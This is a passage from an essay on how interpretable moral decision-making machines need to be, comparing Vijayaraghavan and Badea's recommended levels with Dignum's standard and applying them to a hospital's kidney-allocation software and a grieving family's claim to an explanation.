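Vijayaraghavan and Badea argue that different moral machines need different levels of interpretability, and they recommend a minimum for each kind. The lowest level is a black box, a system whose workings nobody can follow. The next level is post-hoc explanation, followed by a formal understanding of how the system learns and behaves. The highest is *decomposability*, in which people can follow each major decision step by step.

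| Kind of machine | Minimum recommended |
|---|---|
| A black box that people are supposed to trust | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups of people |
| A system with one purpose | Guarantees about how it will behave |
| A general-purpose system | Such guarantees, plus explanations of its steps in each task |
| Many systems working together | Guarantees for each one, combined into guarantees for the whole |

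The general idea is that a machine with more power to affect the world needs a higher level. They also advise against machines that learn morality only from data, because these are more likely to learn improper principles and then apply them in new situations. They prefer a system that starts from stated principles, or one that combines principles with data. They admit the evidence for these rules is limited.

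The kidney software has a single purpose, so the table requires only guarantees about its behaviour. A guarantee that a patient with much more to gain is never passed over for a younger one could well have saved the 60-year-old, but it would not explain to a family why benefit should matter more than youth. Vijayaraghavan and Badea treat interpretability mainly as a tool for finding and fixing faults, and they deliberately leave aside who is responsible for a machine's decisions. They divide the people who need explanations into developers and users, and the patient's family are neither. A small system in one hospital may have little power compared with a chatbot that millions use, but the family's claim to an answer is just as strong.

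In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) set a standard closer to what the family needs. She argued that people should be able to trace a decision to the system's algorithms and data, including an explicit representation of the moral values it uses, and that a machine that makes moral decisions by itself should explain them in moral terms.

The hospital cannot meet this standard for the family of the patient who died by adding explanations now. If the engineer's units determined the ranking, a faithful explanation would show that there was no good reason for it, and the hospital should admit this. If the residents really thought that the young have a stronger claim, somebody at the hospital would have to defend that view or give it up.

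Collecting reasons before ranking anyone is the most promising way for a hospital to have an answer ready, but the hospital also needs software that follows those reasons. It could ask the residents for their reasons, decide which to accept, and build those into a model simple enough to read. Suppose it decided that expected benefit comes first and that youth only breaks ties. The 60-year-old would then have received the kidney, and the hospital might have had to explain its decision to the 30-year-old's family instead. A doctor could tell them that the other patient stood to gain 9 years rather than 4, and that the hospital wants each kidney to add as much life as possible. They might reject that reason, but they would know that the software had followed it and that the doctor was willing to defend it.
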